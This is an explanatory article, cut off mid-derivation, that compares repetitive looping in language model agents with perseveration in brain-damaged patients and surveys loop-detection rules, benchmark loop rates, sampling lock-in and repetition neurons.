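# Perseveration in Language Model Agents and Lessons from Clinical Neuropsychology

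## Agents, loops and perseveration explained

Perseveration means continuing or repeating a response, thought or strategy after it has stopped being appropriate. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes behaviour, have described it in patients since the 1890s. Engineers now see similar behaviour in language model agents. Such an agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a search or a database query, and reading what they return.

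*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a run in which an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent had one tool that found the next unvisited server and another that marked a server as visited. It searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the coordinates 3,0. After some useful work elsewhere, it ran the same search twice more and got 3,0 both times. The search could not return anything else because the agent had not yet marked that server as visited.

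*Perseveration as a Sign of Diffuse and Focal Brain Damage* (Allison, 1966) gives the clinical example of a patient whose brain lesion had impaired speech. An examiner showed the patient everyday objects. The patient reasonably called a fountain pen "a kind of pen". When shown a watch next, the patient said "a pen", then "no", and then "your pen for telling the time". The patient had evidently recognised the watch, since the last answer gives its purpose correctly, but still repeated the word "pen".

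The two cases look alike, but they differ in whether the situation had changed. The examiner had asked a new question, and part of the old answer persisted. The agent faced the same situation each time, and only a different action of its own could have changed it.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. To produce a sentence, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The text the model receives at each step is called its context, and it includes the model's own earlier output. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that each choice changes all the probabilities that follow, and that nothing in the basic procedure checks whether a whole paragraph is repeating itself.

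Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token is chosen 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. The formula is undefined at zero, so by convention the software always takes the top token at that setting, which is called greedy decoding. Chen and colleagues ran their main agent this way by default.

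With greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), the same context gives the same next token, so a run is reproducible apart from small numerical differences. This can't fully explain why an agent repeats an action, because after the first call the context also contains that call and its result.

A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, acts on that text. The harness gives the model the task, a description of the available tools and the history so far. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a function's name and arguments. The harness runs the function, adds the call and the returned observation to the history, and runs the model again. The server-counting run comes from CodeGym, a set of test tasks in which this cycle continues until the agent calls a function named Done with its answer or uses up its budget, normally 30 rounds.

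During a run, the only information the model carries from one step to the next is what the harness puts in the context. When a call fails, harnesses commonly add both the call and its error message because, as *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) puts it, the error is information. Anyone investigating a loop can therefore determine whether the record of the earlier call was in the context when the agent repeated it, but nobody can determine the equivalent for a patient with anything close to that precision.

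A loop here means repetition by an agent that adds no information and makes no progress. Every call may succeed, and the agent may look busy from outside. JetBrains' *What Is an AI Agent Loop?*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of a coding agent that keeps running the same text search through a code base without refining it. Three repeats is a mild case; the longest loop in Armin Catovic's *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (2026) ran to 254.

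### Long runs and reasoning models

Every step lengthens the history, and the context has a maximum length. Even below that maximum, a long history makes each step slower and more expensive. Harnesses therefore use context compression, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary.

Chen and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which the harness keeps the standing instructions, the task and the six most recent messages once the history passes 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words, a low limit for a current model). The same model then writes a summary to replace everything in between, with instructions to preserve exact values, results and actions already taken. In the server-counting run, the harness had compressed thirteen turns before the first of the three searches.

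Compression makes very long runs possible, but it leaves the agent working from a summary of what it did. If the summary omits a completed call, nothing else in the context shows that the call happened, and the agent may repeat it. The agent may also repeat a call that is still recorded in the context, which is a different fault and needs a different fix.

Many agents now use a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it gives an answer or makes a tool call. The model generates this working token by token, like any other text, so it can get stuck in the same way. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "I am giving up" on two identical turns but did not give up.

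Some repetition in this working is normal, though, because a model that checks its result covers the same ground twice. *Right On Q* (2026), a study of reasoning errors, therefore does not label a derivation as looping when the model redoes it in different words, "however unproductive" that may be. This rule concerns repeated text, and an agent can still waste a whole run on one bad idea without writing the same sentence twice.

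### Perseveration from Neisser to Sandson and Albert

Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri (2022), in *We Move or Are We Moved?*, define perseveration broadly as the inappropriate continuation or repetition of a response or activity. A person can perseverate on a movement, a word, a strategy or an emotion. Lamar and Libon (2018), in the encyclopedia entry *Perseveration*, emphasize that the person keeps using a response that no longer fits the context.

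Identifying perseveration takes more than counting repeats, because somebody has to judge that the behaviour has stopped being appropriate. Habitual responding is widespread among animals, and *The rat's not for turning*, a review of research on inflexible behaviour, reports that scientists have always regarded it as efficient, partly because it frees mental resources for other things. Some unwelcome repetition is also not perseveration, such as when a person with a compulsion washes or checks again in response to an intrusive thought.

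The German psychiatrist Clemens Neisser introduced the term in 1894 or 1895 (later accounts give both years). He used it for an observable symptom in which a patient continues an activity after it should have ended, for example by repeatedly speaking or writing a word where it does not belong. Lamar and Libon add that Neisser thought the symptom reflected a single deficit, of unknown nature, that underlay disorders as different as psychosis and aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. *An investigation into the Significance of Perseveration* recounts that in 1900 the psychologist Georg Elias Müller used the word for the tendency of any idea, once it has occurred, to return to consciousness by itself. This tendency is also found in healthy people. Clinicians today use the word in a sense close to Neisser's.

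The assumption of a single symptom came under strain almost at once. In 1905 the neurologist Hugo Liepmann distinguished three forms, which specialists in movement disorders still use:

- Tonic perseveration is an inability to end an action. The patient shakes someone's hand and cannot let go.
- Clonic perseveration is the continuous repetition of an action. Asked to draw one loop, the patient draws loop after loop.
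- Intentional perseveration appears when the patient tries to respond to something new and gives the previous response.

In 1984 Sandson and Albert proposed dividing perseveration into types, each with its own underlying process and region of brain damage. Many later studies follow this division.

In continuous perseveration, an activity goes on past the point where it should end. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* gives the example of a patient who is asked to copy three claps and keeps clapping after the third.

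In recurrent perseveration, a person unintentionally repeats an earlier response when given a later, different prompt, as the patient with the watch did. Another of Allison's patients correctly copied a clock face showing half past three. When given a second clock showing a quarter to twelve, she drew the hands pointing to three o'clock. People with this type often know what they mean to say. *Perseveration happens!* (2007), an essay on patients with fluent aphasia, describes the old word coming suddenly while the patient is consciously trying to say the right one.

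Stuck-in-set perseveration means continuing to follow a rule or approach after it has stopped applying. For example, a person sorting laundry by colour might keep making a white pile and a dark pile after a relative asks for it to be sorted by owner. Only the rule persists. Each garment is new and the person's hands move differently each time, so an observer who compared each movement with the one before would find no repetition.

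The old and new schemes overlap only in part. Liepmann's intentional form has essentially the same definition as recurrent perseveration, and the endless loops on paper would now count as continuous. The 1984 scheme has no separate category for the handshake, and the stuck rule does not clearly fit any of Liepmann's forms. Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri note that researchers still do not agree on a classification, and they use Liepmann's. The three modern types are best taken as a useful description of what an observer sees, which leaves open whether each has one cause.

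### Executive control and mental set

Executive control refers to the mental functions that hold a goal, monitor results, suppress habitual responses and change plan. A mental set is the rule or approach a person has adopted for the task in hand, such as "sort by colour". It saves effort because the person doesn't have to decide afresh how to handle each item. But when feedback shows that the rule no longer works, the person has to notice, drop it and find another. Psychologists call this set-shifting, and card sorting tests measure it by changing the correct rule without warning. *The rat's not for turning* observes that "perseveration" in cognitive research most often refers to a failure of this kind, in which an abstract rule about what leads to what persists after it has stopped being useful.

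People can perseverate without any injury to the frontal lobes, which doctors have long linked with executive control. *Intrusions and Perseverations* (Shindler et al., 1984) confirmed this, and suggested that a failure to monitor one's own speech probably contributes alongside an inability to change mental set.

An agent has no obvious counterpart to the frontal lobes. The harness keeps the goal available by leaving the task in the context, the model chooses the next action, and often nothing monitors progress unless an engineer has added a check. We can reasonably test whether an agent performs the jobs listed above, but a poor result would not show that it has a damaged version of the human faculty.

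### Why similar behaviour does not establish a similar cause

Allison summarises two cases that the Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria published in 1965, both of women with massive frontal tumours. A doctor could have recorded both as "perseveration, frontal tumour", but the women had different difficulties. One switched easily between tasks but could not finish a movement once she had begun it, and kept repeating it. The other could stop a movement but had trouble switching to a different one.

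Shindler et al. found a similar split between perseverations and intrusions, errors in which earlier material turns up where it does not belong. The number of intrusions a patient made correlated only weakly with the number of perseverations. The researchers concluded that separate mechanisms probably produce the two errors, even though they seem nearly the same.

It can be hard to infer why a patient repeats an action, even with the patient in the room. In *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task*, Niki, Maruyama and colleagues (2014) asked 15 people to draw a human figure after surgery for tumours in the right frontal lobe. Eight drew hands with too many fingers. Although this looked like continuous perseveration, in which a person fails to stop adding strokes, the woman who first showed the effect could draw an octopus with eight tentacles from memory and copy a flower with the right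 number of petals. None of the patients perseverated in speech. Niki and colleagues therefore leaned towards a narrower explanation, a fault in attention to the body. The patients were surprised when the examiner directed their attention to the hands they had drawn.

If similar-looking errors can have different causes in two human brains, they are even weaker evidence of a shared cause in a human brain and a language model. How much this matters depends on what is borrowed from neuropsychology. A vocabulary for describing repetition requires only that the behaviour be alike. For a clinical test to be useful, a wrong answer must also mean roughly the same thing in an agent as in a patient. A treatment that works by acting on a cause will not help if the agent lacks that cause. The comparison therefore needs to be tested separately at each step, from recognising a loop to checking a repair,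 because success at one step is little guarantee of success at the next.

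## Deciding whether a repetition is a fault and what kind it is

The log of a long agent run usually contains repeated calls, many of them harmless. An agent that has started a slow job on a server has to check more than once whether the job has finished, and one that has edited a program should rerun the same tests. In Chen and colleagues' CodeGym runs, 29.9% of the main agent's repeated calls returned new information.

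A repeated call can be useful even when the result is the same. If a test fails with the same message before and after an edit, the second failure shows that the edit did not fix the problem. A "still running" status is also useful to an agent that has to wait. The observer therefore has to ask whether anything relevant could have changed since the last call, and in the server-counting run nothing could have.

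### How clinicians tell perseveration from other repetition

Clinicians face the same question, since a response counts as perseveration only once it has stopped being appropriate. Even then, a single such response is weak evidence of illness. Ramage, Bayles and colleagues gave 60 healthy adults, half aged 20 to 35 and half aged 60 to 75, four tests on which brain-damaged patients perseverate. Perseverations made up 4% of all responses, and neither age nor gender made a difference. A card-sorting test produced the most. Engineers need a similar baseline, which means counting repeats in successful runs as well as failed ones.

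Clinicians also have to rule out other kinds of repetition. Christman, Boutsen and Buckingham (2004), in *Perseveration and Other Repetitive Verbal Behaviors*, contrast perseveration with several of them, including stuttering and the following:

- Echolalia is the repetition of what another person has just said.
- Palilalia is the involuntary repetition of one's own words, which occurs in Parkinson's disease.
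- An automatism is a stock word or string of sounds that comes out whatever the person is trying to say.
- *Conduite d'approche* is a series of attempts at a word that get closer to it. Someone aiming for "umbrella" might say "umbra", "umbrel" and then "umbrella". In *conduite d'écart* the attempts drift further away.

Outside speech, clinicians distinguish perseveration from stereotypy, a fixed movement such as rocking that recurs regardless of the task, and from compulsion.

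Deciding whether a repetition is a fault, and what kind, takes more than one piece of evidence. Christman and colleagues suggest looking at how fluently the patient speaks, how many different utterances the patient can produce, what task brought out the repetition, and whether the words carry an intended meaning. The diagnosis and the site of the brain damage can also help. The number of utterances matters because a patient who can say only one word will give it in answer to every question, whether or not an earlier answer is persisting.

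Some of this transfers easily to agents. An agent that moves around a grid has perhaps four possible moves and cannot avoid repeating them, so a repeated move means little. If an agent with thirty tools keeps making the same call, the repetition needs more explaining. The repetition may also resemble echolalia, in which a patient repeats another person's words, so it is useful to search the observations for the repeated text in case the agent is copying a tool's output.

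*Conduite d'approche* is probably the most useful comparison, because it is defined by whether successive attempts get closer to the target. If the number of failing tests drops from nine to four to one, the agent is making progress, however often it calls the test tool. The criterion for compulsion is hard to apply to agents because it depends on what the person feels, and a log contains no comparable evidence.

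### Rules that a program can apply

Nobody can read every log this closely, so researchers have written rules that software can apply without information about what the agent was trying to do. The rules differ in what they compare and in whether the repeats must be consecutive.

The rule in Chen and colleagues' paper compares each step with every earlier step of the run. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation it returned. The signature of the step is

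$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t),\, o_t)$$

where $\kappa$ removes differences in spacing and in the order of arguments. Step $t$ is a looping action if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. The two observations must match byte for byte, and one looping action is enough to make the whole run a looping run. The rule suits CodeGym, whose authors built it from static coding problems, so the agent has no slow jobs to wait for. It would work badly with a tool that prints the current time beside its result, because no two observations would ever match.

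*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network of government AI safety institutes tested agents on hacking puzzles. One of the two rules it used detects repetitive action, defined as using the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns. In the paper's example, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. That looks like a command in a text adventure, where heading north three times can take a player through three different rooms. The rule can't establish whether the agent was stuck, because it ignores what the tool returned.

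Their second rule detects stagnant reasoning. It compares the text of the agent's reasoning on consecutive turns by Jaccard similarity, a measure of overlap between two sets:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarity between two turns is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. Reasoning counts as stagnant when the similarity is above 75%. This rule flagged the agent that wrote "I am giving up" on two identical turns.

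*TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing how agents improve during a run, looks at the state of the environment. A cycle is a stretch of the run that starts and ends in the same state and contains no smaller cycle. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one. The first cycle is free, since an agent may go back in order to try another path. A cycle counts as a loop only when it repeats the cycle immediately before it, with the same states and the same actions. The loop ratio is then

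$$\text{LR} = \frac{\text{actions in repeated cycles}}{\text{all actions}}$$

Suppose an agent on a grid steps left, right, left, then right. The first pair of moves brings it back to where it started, and the second pair repeats the first. Two of the four actions are loop actions, so the ratio is 50%.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) uses the loosest rule. In its game, an agent must get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, within 30 steps. A game contains a loop if the agent visits any page more than once, so the rule also counts games in which the agent sensibly backs out of a dead end.

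### One trace scored under four rules

In the following invented trace, the agent has to repair a program that fails a date test. The tests always give the same result for the same code, and the fault is unrelated to time zones. "Exact repeat" is the rule in Chen and colleagues' paper, "three in a row" and "similar reasoning" are the two rules in the joint testing, and "repeated cycle" is the rule in *TIDE*, with the program's code as the state.

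| Step | Reasoning | Call | Observation | Rules that flag the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | See what fails. | run tests | date test failed | none |
| 2 | Times may need converting. | edit time zone code | saved | none |
| 3 | Check whether that worked. | run tests | date test failed | exact repeat |
| 4 | The fault must be in the time zone code, so search for bug. | search "time zone bug" | no matches | none |
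| 5 | The fault must be in the time zone code, so search for error. | search "time zone error" | no matches | similar reasoning |
| 6 | The fault must be in the time zone code, so search for problem. | search "time zone problem" | no matches | similar reasoning |
| 7 | Let me see where things stand. | run tests | date test failed | exact repeat |
| 8 | Perhaps a fresh run will pass. | run tests | date test failed | exact repeat, repeated cycle |

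A careful reader would probably object to steps 6, 7 and 8, and none of the rules picks out exactly those.

The exact-repeat rule correctly flags steps 7 and 8 but wrongly flags step 3. Step 3 has the same call and observation as step 1, but the agent had edited the code in between and needed to check whether the edit had worked. Adding the code version to each signature would remove this false alarm and still catch steps 7 and 8.

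The three-in-a-row rule flags nothing, because the agent ran the tests only twice in succession at the end. One more run would have triggered it. The rule would also flag an agent that checked a server three times to see whether a job was done and found on the third check that it was.

Only the reasoning rule flags the searches. The reasoning at steps 4 and 5 shares 11 of 13 distinct words, a similarity of 85%. In this part of the trace, the agent keeps pursuing a wrong idea but rewords its query, so every call is new. The rule depends on wording, though, so it would miss an agent that rephrased the same idea in its reasoning each time.

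The loop ratio is one action in eight, or 12.5%. Step 7 repeats step 3 in the same state, but the searches came between them, so the two cycles are not consecutive.

Implementations of the loop ratio are worth testing on an alternating sequence. The left-right-left-right example contains a loop under the equations in *TIDE*, but the paper's pseudocode would miss it because it stores only the latest cycle. After the third move, that cycle is "right, left", which overlaps the "left, right" cycle that the fourth move completes but doesn't match it. If the published ratios come from the same procedure, they leave out all back-and-forth loops of this kind.

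### How often agents loop

Seah and colleagues applied their rules to two open models, which they call E and F. The agents worked on 79 hacking puzzles and a harder set of 40, with ten attempts at each puzzle. Model E made the same call three times in a row in 28.9% of samples, and Model F in 12.4%. Under the reasoning rule, the figures were 55.3% and 3.6%. Model E looped about twice as often as Model F by the first rule and about fifteen times as often by the reasoning rule.

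Model F looped less than Model E, but it also solved fewer attempts on the easier set (56.5%, compared with 67.5% for Model E). Part of the difference in looping comes from how the two models failed, since an agent that quits early has less time to loop. With the standard prompt, Model F abandoned about 40% of the runs it failed, and Model E fewer than 10%. On the harder set, Model E used up its whole allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs.

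More varied tool calls did not guarantee progress either. Seah and colleagues also counted how many different tool calls Model E made on the easier set. When they raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, that number rose by about 142% and the average score fell by about 39%.

In LLM-WikiRace, looping rose steeply with difficulty. The shortest route from the starting page to the target page was three or four links in easy games, five or six in medium ones, and seven or eight in hard ones.

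| Difficulty | Model | Games with a loop | Looping games the model still solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 62% |
| Medium | Kimi K2 | 73% | 29% |
| Medium | Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 17% |
| Hard | Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 10% |
| Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 12% |

The last figure is 1% in the main text of the paper but 12% in an appendix. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 18% of the hard games overall. It could not have solved more than about 9% if it had solved only 1% of its looping games, so 12% must be right.

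The two medium rows show why recovery is worth reporting separately. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B looped equally often, but Kimi K2 escaped the loop and won nearly twice as often. Noticing the loop did not reliably help. Ziomek and colleagues read a sample of games by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the models acknowledged the repeated page in their reasoning in nearly all the looping games. In many of those games, the agent still kept switching between neighbouring pages until it ran out of steps.

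Gemini 3 solved every hard game in which it did not loop. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in CodeGym, where Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 41.4% of looping runs and 12.8% of the others. For the much weaker Qwen3-8B, the figures were 84.9% and 67.7%. A loop is therefore a good warning sign of failure, but these comparisons don't establish how many failures the loops caused. A hard task can cause both the loop and the failure. An unsolved game also lasts the full 30 steps, which gives the agent more chances to revisit a page.

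How often an agent loops depends as much on the environment as on the model. In *TIDE*, 36.7% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's actions in a simulated web shop were part of loops, compared with 0.3% in a simulated household. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share was 1.4% on one set of desktop computer tasks and 21.6% on another that used Windows.

*TIDE* reports that larger models in the same family loop less, and this was true in most environments. One exception was FrozenLake, a grid with holes to avoid, where the loop ratio was 32.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 37.7% for the much larger Qwen3-30B version. The strongest models in the study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, stayed at or below 0.2% in all five text environments.

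A loop rate therefore can't be interpreted without the rule for counting loops, the task and the time limit, so rates from different studies can't be ranked together. Most of these models are also no longer current. The newer Gemini 3.6 Flash still looped in CodeGym, but its context was deliberately kept small, which makes loops more likely.

### Sorting recorded cases by clinical type

Loops have also occurred in products. Catovic describes an internal data agent at the software company Funnel, which randomly assigned each new task to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 responded more than twice as fast per call, but it averaged 19 tool calls per task against Claude's 11, and its tasks took 14% longer. In one run it executed the same successful database query 113 times, and in another it executed one 254 times.

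This looks like continuous perseveration, an activity that goes on past its proper end, but one of the two runs fits the stuck-in-set type better. In that run, the agent was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only the first 20 rows of any result. It still had a reasonable goal that it had not reached, but it persisted with a method that had failed. The sequence of calls would look the same in either case, so an engineer has to work out the agent's goal from its task and written reasoning to choose between the labels.

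In *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*, lmccall, a user of OpenAI's forum, posted a different kind of case. The user had asked the model 5.4-mini to recommend a dependency graph generator, a program that maps which parts of a code base rely on which others. The model named a tool called Repotoire. When it had to name a second tool, it repeated Repotoire more than a dozen times, between remarks such as "skip duplication" and "stop looping", before naming Depwire and describing it properly. It named Repotoire again under the next heading.

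This is close to recurrent perseveration. Each heading required something new, but the model repeated the old name. The name also returned after a correct answer, which fits the recurrent type because a continuous activity would have had no gap. The model closely resembles Allison's patient, who said "a pen", then "no", but the patient went on to describe the watch correctly, while the model's corrections mostly led to the same name again. The model made no tool calls, so a rule that compares calls would not have detected the repetition.

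The clearest stuck-in-set case comes from LLM-WikiRace, where Gemini 3 had to reach the page for Rojhuwas, a village in India. By step 8 it had reached the page for Rewari, the headquarters of the right district, and it then moved on to Bawal, the subdistrict that contains the village. Neither page linked to the village. The model spent most of its remaining steps going back and forth between the two, with a few visits to pages for other nearby places. Each move had a sensible reason, since a page about the area ought to list its villages. The assumption that the link had to be close by persisted throughout these moves.

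In another game Gemini 3 went from the Parthenon page to Athens at step 9 and again at step 15, giving much the same argument both times. At step 26 it mentioned the loop in its reasoning, chose Ephesus instead, and won within the 30 steps. Under Ziomek and colleagues' rule, both games count as loops, although the model eventually changed its approach in the second.

Some agent loops have no good clinical counterpart. Suppose one agent writes code and another reviews it, and each keeps handing the task back because it treats the next step as the other's job. Two office workers with no neurological disorder can get into the same loop. Each message is a reasonable reply to the one before, and the repetition may not show up in either agent's log alone, so the engineer has to follow the task as it passes between them.

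A second kind of repetition occurs when context compression removes the record of a call, so the agent makes the call again. When a person repeats a question because they have forgotten the answer, clinicians treat it as a memory problem rather than perseveration.

### What the clinical types can and cannot explain

Among patients, some of the three types are much more common than others. Helm-Estabrooks, Ramage and colleagues gave two verbal and two non-verbal tasks to 30 people with aphasia after a stroke (*Perseverative behaviour in fluent and non-fluent aphasic adults*, 1998). Twenty-eight perseverated at least once. Recurrent perseveration was the most common type, while 18 people showed the continuous type and two the stuck-in-set type. People with more severe aphasia perseverated more, but time since the stroke made no difference.

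These proportions describe people with aphasia on four particular tasks. They are weak evidence about patients with other kinds of brain damage and no evidence of what an engineer should expect from agents. Task choice alone can change the results. Helm-Estabrooks and colleagues found no difference in how often patients with fluent and non-fluent aphasia perseverated, but Shindler et al., who used three verbal tasks, found perseveration in 83% of patients with Wernicke's aphasia, a fluent type, and 50% of those with Broca's aphasia, a non-fluent type.

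The counts do show that the types overlap. If "most common" means that more than 18 people showed recurrent perseveration, then at least nine of the 28 showed both the recurrent and the continuous type. This bears on an old dispute over whether each type has its own mechanism, as Sandson and Albert held. Goldberg and Tucker had earlier proposed a single mechanism that can affect different levels of an action, from one stroke of the pen to a whole activity. On their view, a patient who cannot stop drawing loops and one who cannot leave an old task have the same fault at different levels.

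Patients who show both types of perseveration fit either account, since one stroke can easily damage two mechanisms. Patients who show only one type also fit either account. Of Luria's two patients, one could not stop a movement and the other could not switch to a new one. Sandson and Albert's view attributes this difference to two mechanisms, and Goldberg and Tucker's attributes it to one mechanism failing at two levels. A treatment that reduced one type but not the other in the same patient would be harder to explain with a single mechanism.

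An engineer can use the labels without taking a side, because each one indicates what to compare in the log. For continuous repetition, the engineer compares successive calls and their observations. For the recurrent type, they compare the answers given to different requests, and for the stuck-in-set type, they compare the plan behind each call, since the calls themselves may all be different. Software can easily make the first comparison, but the third usually needs a reader who understands the task.

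## Finding the cause when a model repeats its own text

The simplest repetition to diagnose is a model repeating its own text, because it involves no tool, only the model and the software that picks its tokens. This happens in agents too. Chen and Wang (2026) note in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that open-weight models can repeat a line until their token budget runs out, even inside reasoning and tool calls. What starts such a loop often differs from what keeps it going, and an engineer may need to know both.

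### How repeated text sustains itself

A model might write "Let me check the total again" and, a little later, write "Let me check" again. Training text that repeats a few words often repeats the rest, so the model has learned to raise the probability of the words that followed last time, "the total again". If the software picks them, the context contains two complete copies of the sentence, which makes a third even more likely.

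Holtzman and colleagues documented degenerate text of this kind in 2020. In 2022, Xu and colleagues measured how a model becomes more likely to repeat a sentence the more often it has already appeared, and named the effect self-reinforcement. Chen and Wang have since extended the measurement to eleven newer open models and up to 200 repetitions.

A loop continues only if the software picks the expected token at every position. If the repeated passage has $L$ tokens, and $q_l$ is the probability of the $l$-th one, the probability of another complete copy is

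$$Q = \prod_{l=1}^{L} q_l$$

For a passage of 20 tokens, $Q$ is 12% if each token has a probability of 0.9, and 82% if each has 0.99. A modest rise in the probability of each token therefore makes a loop much harder to leave.

Those figures assume that the software samples from every possible token, but many systems discard the unlikely ones first. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to reduce degenerate text, keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. If each token in the loop has a probability of 0.9, it reaches that threshold alone and is the only token kept. The chance of another copy of the 20-token passage then rises from 12% to 100%.

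Chen and Wang call such a position locked. They fed models passages repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages stayed locked through the last ten repetitions, while none did without a cut-off. Top-p sampling is meant to prevent loops, but it can keep a model from leaving one that has already begun.

The same model with the same settings can escape a loop in one program but not in another, because programs apply temperature and top-p in different orders. The transformers library applies temperature first by default, so a temperature of 0.7 sharpens the probabilities before top-p is applied, and a raw probability of about 0.82 is enough to lock a position. In llama.cpp, top-p comes first, so temperature has no effect on the lock.

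### Induction heads and repetition neurons

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network, whose units are called neurons. Some attention heads, called induction heads, help the model copy earlier text. After the model reads "c d e c d e", an induction head attends to the "c" that followed the first "e", which makes "c" more likely to come next.

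Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons linked to repetition. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four small models and compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after. Only a few neurons showed a large difference. In Gemma-2B, the activation of the four neurons with the largest differences kept rising as the repetition went on.

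Switching these neurons off at the start of the repetition reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Boosting them made previously normal texts repetitive. In one example, the model finished its current sentence and then began to copy text from before the intervention, so the neurons seem to promote copying in general more than repeating the latest word. They are only part of the explanation, because most of the repetition remained when they were off, and boosting randomly chosen neurons also made many texts repeat.

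*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested what else a model loses when these parts stop working. LLaMA-3.1-8B received ten labelled examples and then had to classify a new item, for instance by whether four letters followed a pattern such as XHXH. The paper measured recall, the share of patterned items that the model labelled correctly.

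| Part switched off | Fall in recall, in percentage points | Effect on repetitive text |
|---|---|---|
| The 3% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour | 53 to 77 | sharp drop |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers | 38 to 68 | drop of up to 40% |
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle fifth | 2 to 7 | some reduction |

The ranges cover five tasks, and on three of them recall fell by more than 90% when the researchers disabled the induction heads and the late neurons together. The parts that sustain loops are largely the ones that let a model learn from examples in its prompt. An agent probably relies on them whenever it copies the format of an earlier tool call, so disabling them all would be a poor fix. Intervening on the middle-layer neurons is a compromise, but only someone who runs the model on their own hardware can do it.

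### Identical loops with different mechanisms

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, made the same model produce the same loop in two ways. They prompted Pythia-1.4b with the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written passages. With greedy decoding, 82% of these prompts led to repetition. For each resulting loop, they built a second prompt containing only the repeated text, written twice.

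The model produced the same words after both prompts, but in different ways. After natural text, it gave the loop high probability from the first cycle, and many attention heads each contributed a little. After the bare passage, the loop's probability started much lower and jumped once the context held two copies. A few heads then contributed most of the increase, while others lowered the loop's probability. Two heads were active in both conditions but peaked about two cycles later after natural text, probably because the model first had to write the copies that the other prompt supplied.

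The loops also responded differently to randomness. When Mahaut and Franzon put several copies in the prompt and switched to top-p sampling, the bare-passage loops kept almost the same wording, while the natural ones often changed into loops with different wording. The models were small by current standards, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed less difference between the conditions. Even so, two loops that look identical in a log may need different fixes.

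### How learning errors start a loop

Self-reinforcement doesn't explain why a model starts repeating itself, because there must already be something to reinforce. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this question by giving nine open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram, a stretch of 30 consecutive words or symbols, appeared at least 20 times.

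The rule has to be strict because mathematical working legitimately repeats text. When the researchers tried a looser rule of 10-grams and ten appearances, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, caused by repetition such as a formula used many times in the solution.

Some of the nine models were made by distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns from text written by a larger one (the teacher). At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute most of the gap to errors in learning.

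Results by problem difficulty support the same conclusion. The researchers ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared looping on the hardest 20 and the easiest 20 at a temperature of zero. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hard problems and 13% at the easy ones. The exceptions were two Phi-4 reasoning models, which looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck on sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They had trouble stopping once they had an answer, and they reached that point more often on easy problems.

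### Why an easy step can beat the right one

Pipis and colleagues proved a small result showing how a learning error can produce a loop. Suppose that, at some point in a solution, the training text restates a known fact with probability $p$ and otherwise takes a step that makes progress. Restating is easy to learn, and it leads back to the same point. The step that makes progress depends on the problem. It is one of $n$ candidates, each right equally often, and the student model can't predict which is right in a given case.

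Let the student give probability $q_0$ to the restatement and $q_i$ to candidate $i$. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the step that came next:

$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another cannot lower the loss, which requires the same ratio for every step:

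$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \frac{(1-p)/n}{q_i} = \mu$$

This gives $q_0 = p/\mu$ and $q_i = (1-p)/(n\mu)$. These add up to $1/\mu$, so $\mu = 1$ and

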